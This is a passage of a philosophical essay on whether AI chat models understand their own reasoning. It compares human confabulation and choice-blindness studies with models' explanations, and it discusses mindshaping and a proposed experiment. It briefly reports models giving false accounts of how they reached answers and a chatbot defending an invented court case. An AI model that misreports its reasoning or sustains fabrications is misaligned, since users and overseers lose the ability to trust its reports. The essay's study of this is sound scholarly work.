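If the question is whether a system understands its own reasoning, treating machines and people equally therefore counts against the machine. Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 was wrong in much the way that the shopper's explanation of her choice was, and we should not credit either with that understanding. The human cases can only support crediting a machine with understanding of the subject matter.

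The teacher is a much better example for that purpose, because she understands the sum without access to what caused her answer. She can still bring to mind a good reason why the answer is right, so she has reflectively accessible grounds for her belief, although they did not produce it. A defender of the requirement for such grounds can accept this example. Grimm's infants, who seem to see what depends on what without being able to reflect on it, are a more serious problem for the requirement than any adult who confabulates.

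The example of the teacher still rules out one argument against machines. If a chat model does not understand a sum because the reason it gives did not produce its answer, then by the same test the teacher does not understand one either. A critic could object instead that writing a reason down is not reflection, but people's poor access to the causes of their judgements does not support that objection.

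We can treat people and models equally and still give the same explanation more credit when it comes from one than from the other. A good explanation is a more reliable sign of ability in a child than in GPT-4o, which could state a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it. It is fair to ask a model for evidence beyond its explanation, as long as we would ask the same of a person whose explanations were as poor a guide to her abilities.

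Ordinary conversation makes it easy to confuse the two things a person might understand. When asked what she believed, Roessler's imagined expert thought about world politics rather than her own psychology. He has her explain that she had assumed this was "a political interview, not a psychiatric assessment". Similarly, someone who asks a colleague how she got 95 may only want a reason to accept the answer. If so, they have little cause to check whether she reached it the way she says.

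### Making an explanation come true

Peters thinks the comparison between people and machines overlooks what people do *after* they explain themselves. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of relevant experience. She has now committed herself to that reason, because her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone with even less experience the next day. This gives her a motive to start deciding by experience, even if something else decided the first case. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because a person who ascribes a reason to herself also shapes her mind to fit it.

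Some studies of choice blindness support this. When participants later chose again between the same two faces, those who had received the wrong photograph tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled people about which side of an issue they had supported. Many accepted the false report and gave reasons for the position attributed to them. Their attitudes shifted toward that position, and the shift lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

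The AI systems that Peters has in mind cannot change their decisions to match their explanations, because one program makes the decision and another explains it. A program called LIME, for example, makes small changes to the input, records how the decision changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. It has no influence on the program it describes. If it attributes a prediction about reoffending to a prisoner's age when the real factor was ethnicity, the error will persist until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave the same false explanation could begin to decide by age, which would make her explanation true of later cases.

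Peters also argues that people's reasons are generally reliable, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. This argument is weaker, because criticism can correct only the inconsistencies that other people can notice. Nisbett and Wilson's observers shared the participants' mistaken theories about what influences people, so they would have found nothing to criticise. The shopper could choose whatever was on the right for years, and her friends would still accept what she said about the knit.

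A chat model differs from the systems in Peters's argument because the same network gives the answer and the explanation, and the explanation then becomes part of its input. Suppose a model rejects an applicant for lack of experience, and the user then asks about another applicant in the same conversation. The stated reason can now affect the next verdict, which is the kind of feedback Peters found missing.

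ChatGPT went on defending an invented court case because it had already mentioned the case, so the effect may have little to do with keeping a commitment. But the participants who kept choosing a face they had originally rejected were also being consistent with a mistake. A clearer difference is that the effect lasts longer in people. The false political opinions survived for a week, whereas a model normally starts a new conversation with no record of what it said in the last one. A system that saved its explanations and read them before each new decision would be more like the recruiter.

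Researchers could test how far a model's stated reasons control its later decisions by borrowing the method of the choice-blindness experiments. After the model explained that it had rejected an applicant for lack of experience, they would replace that reason in the conversation with another plausible one, such as poor references, and ask the model to judge more applicants. If its verdicts followed the planted reason, its explanations would be regulating its behaviour. The training that Guo and colleagues used works in the opposite direction, making explanations follow behaviour.

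Regulation of this kind would make some later explanations true, and not by luck. The recruiter may have mentioned experience only because it sounded respectable, but if she then judges candidates by experience, her statement helps produce the decisions it describes. Her first explanation becomes no more accurate, however. Peters accepts that nobody can change what caused a past decision, and a user who asks how a model got its answer is usually asking about the past.

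People often know what they are doing because they have decided to do it. Roessler adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a man fiddling with his cigarettes can say immediately that he is counting them. He does not have to watch his hands to find out, because his intention to count guides what he does. If a model writes that it will add two long numbers by carrying, and then does so digit by digit, it can use that plan in a similar way when it says what it is doing. Haiku wrote no such plan before it answered 95 in a single word.
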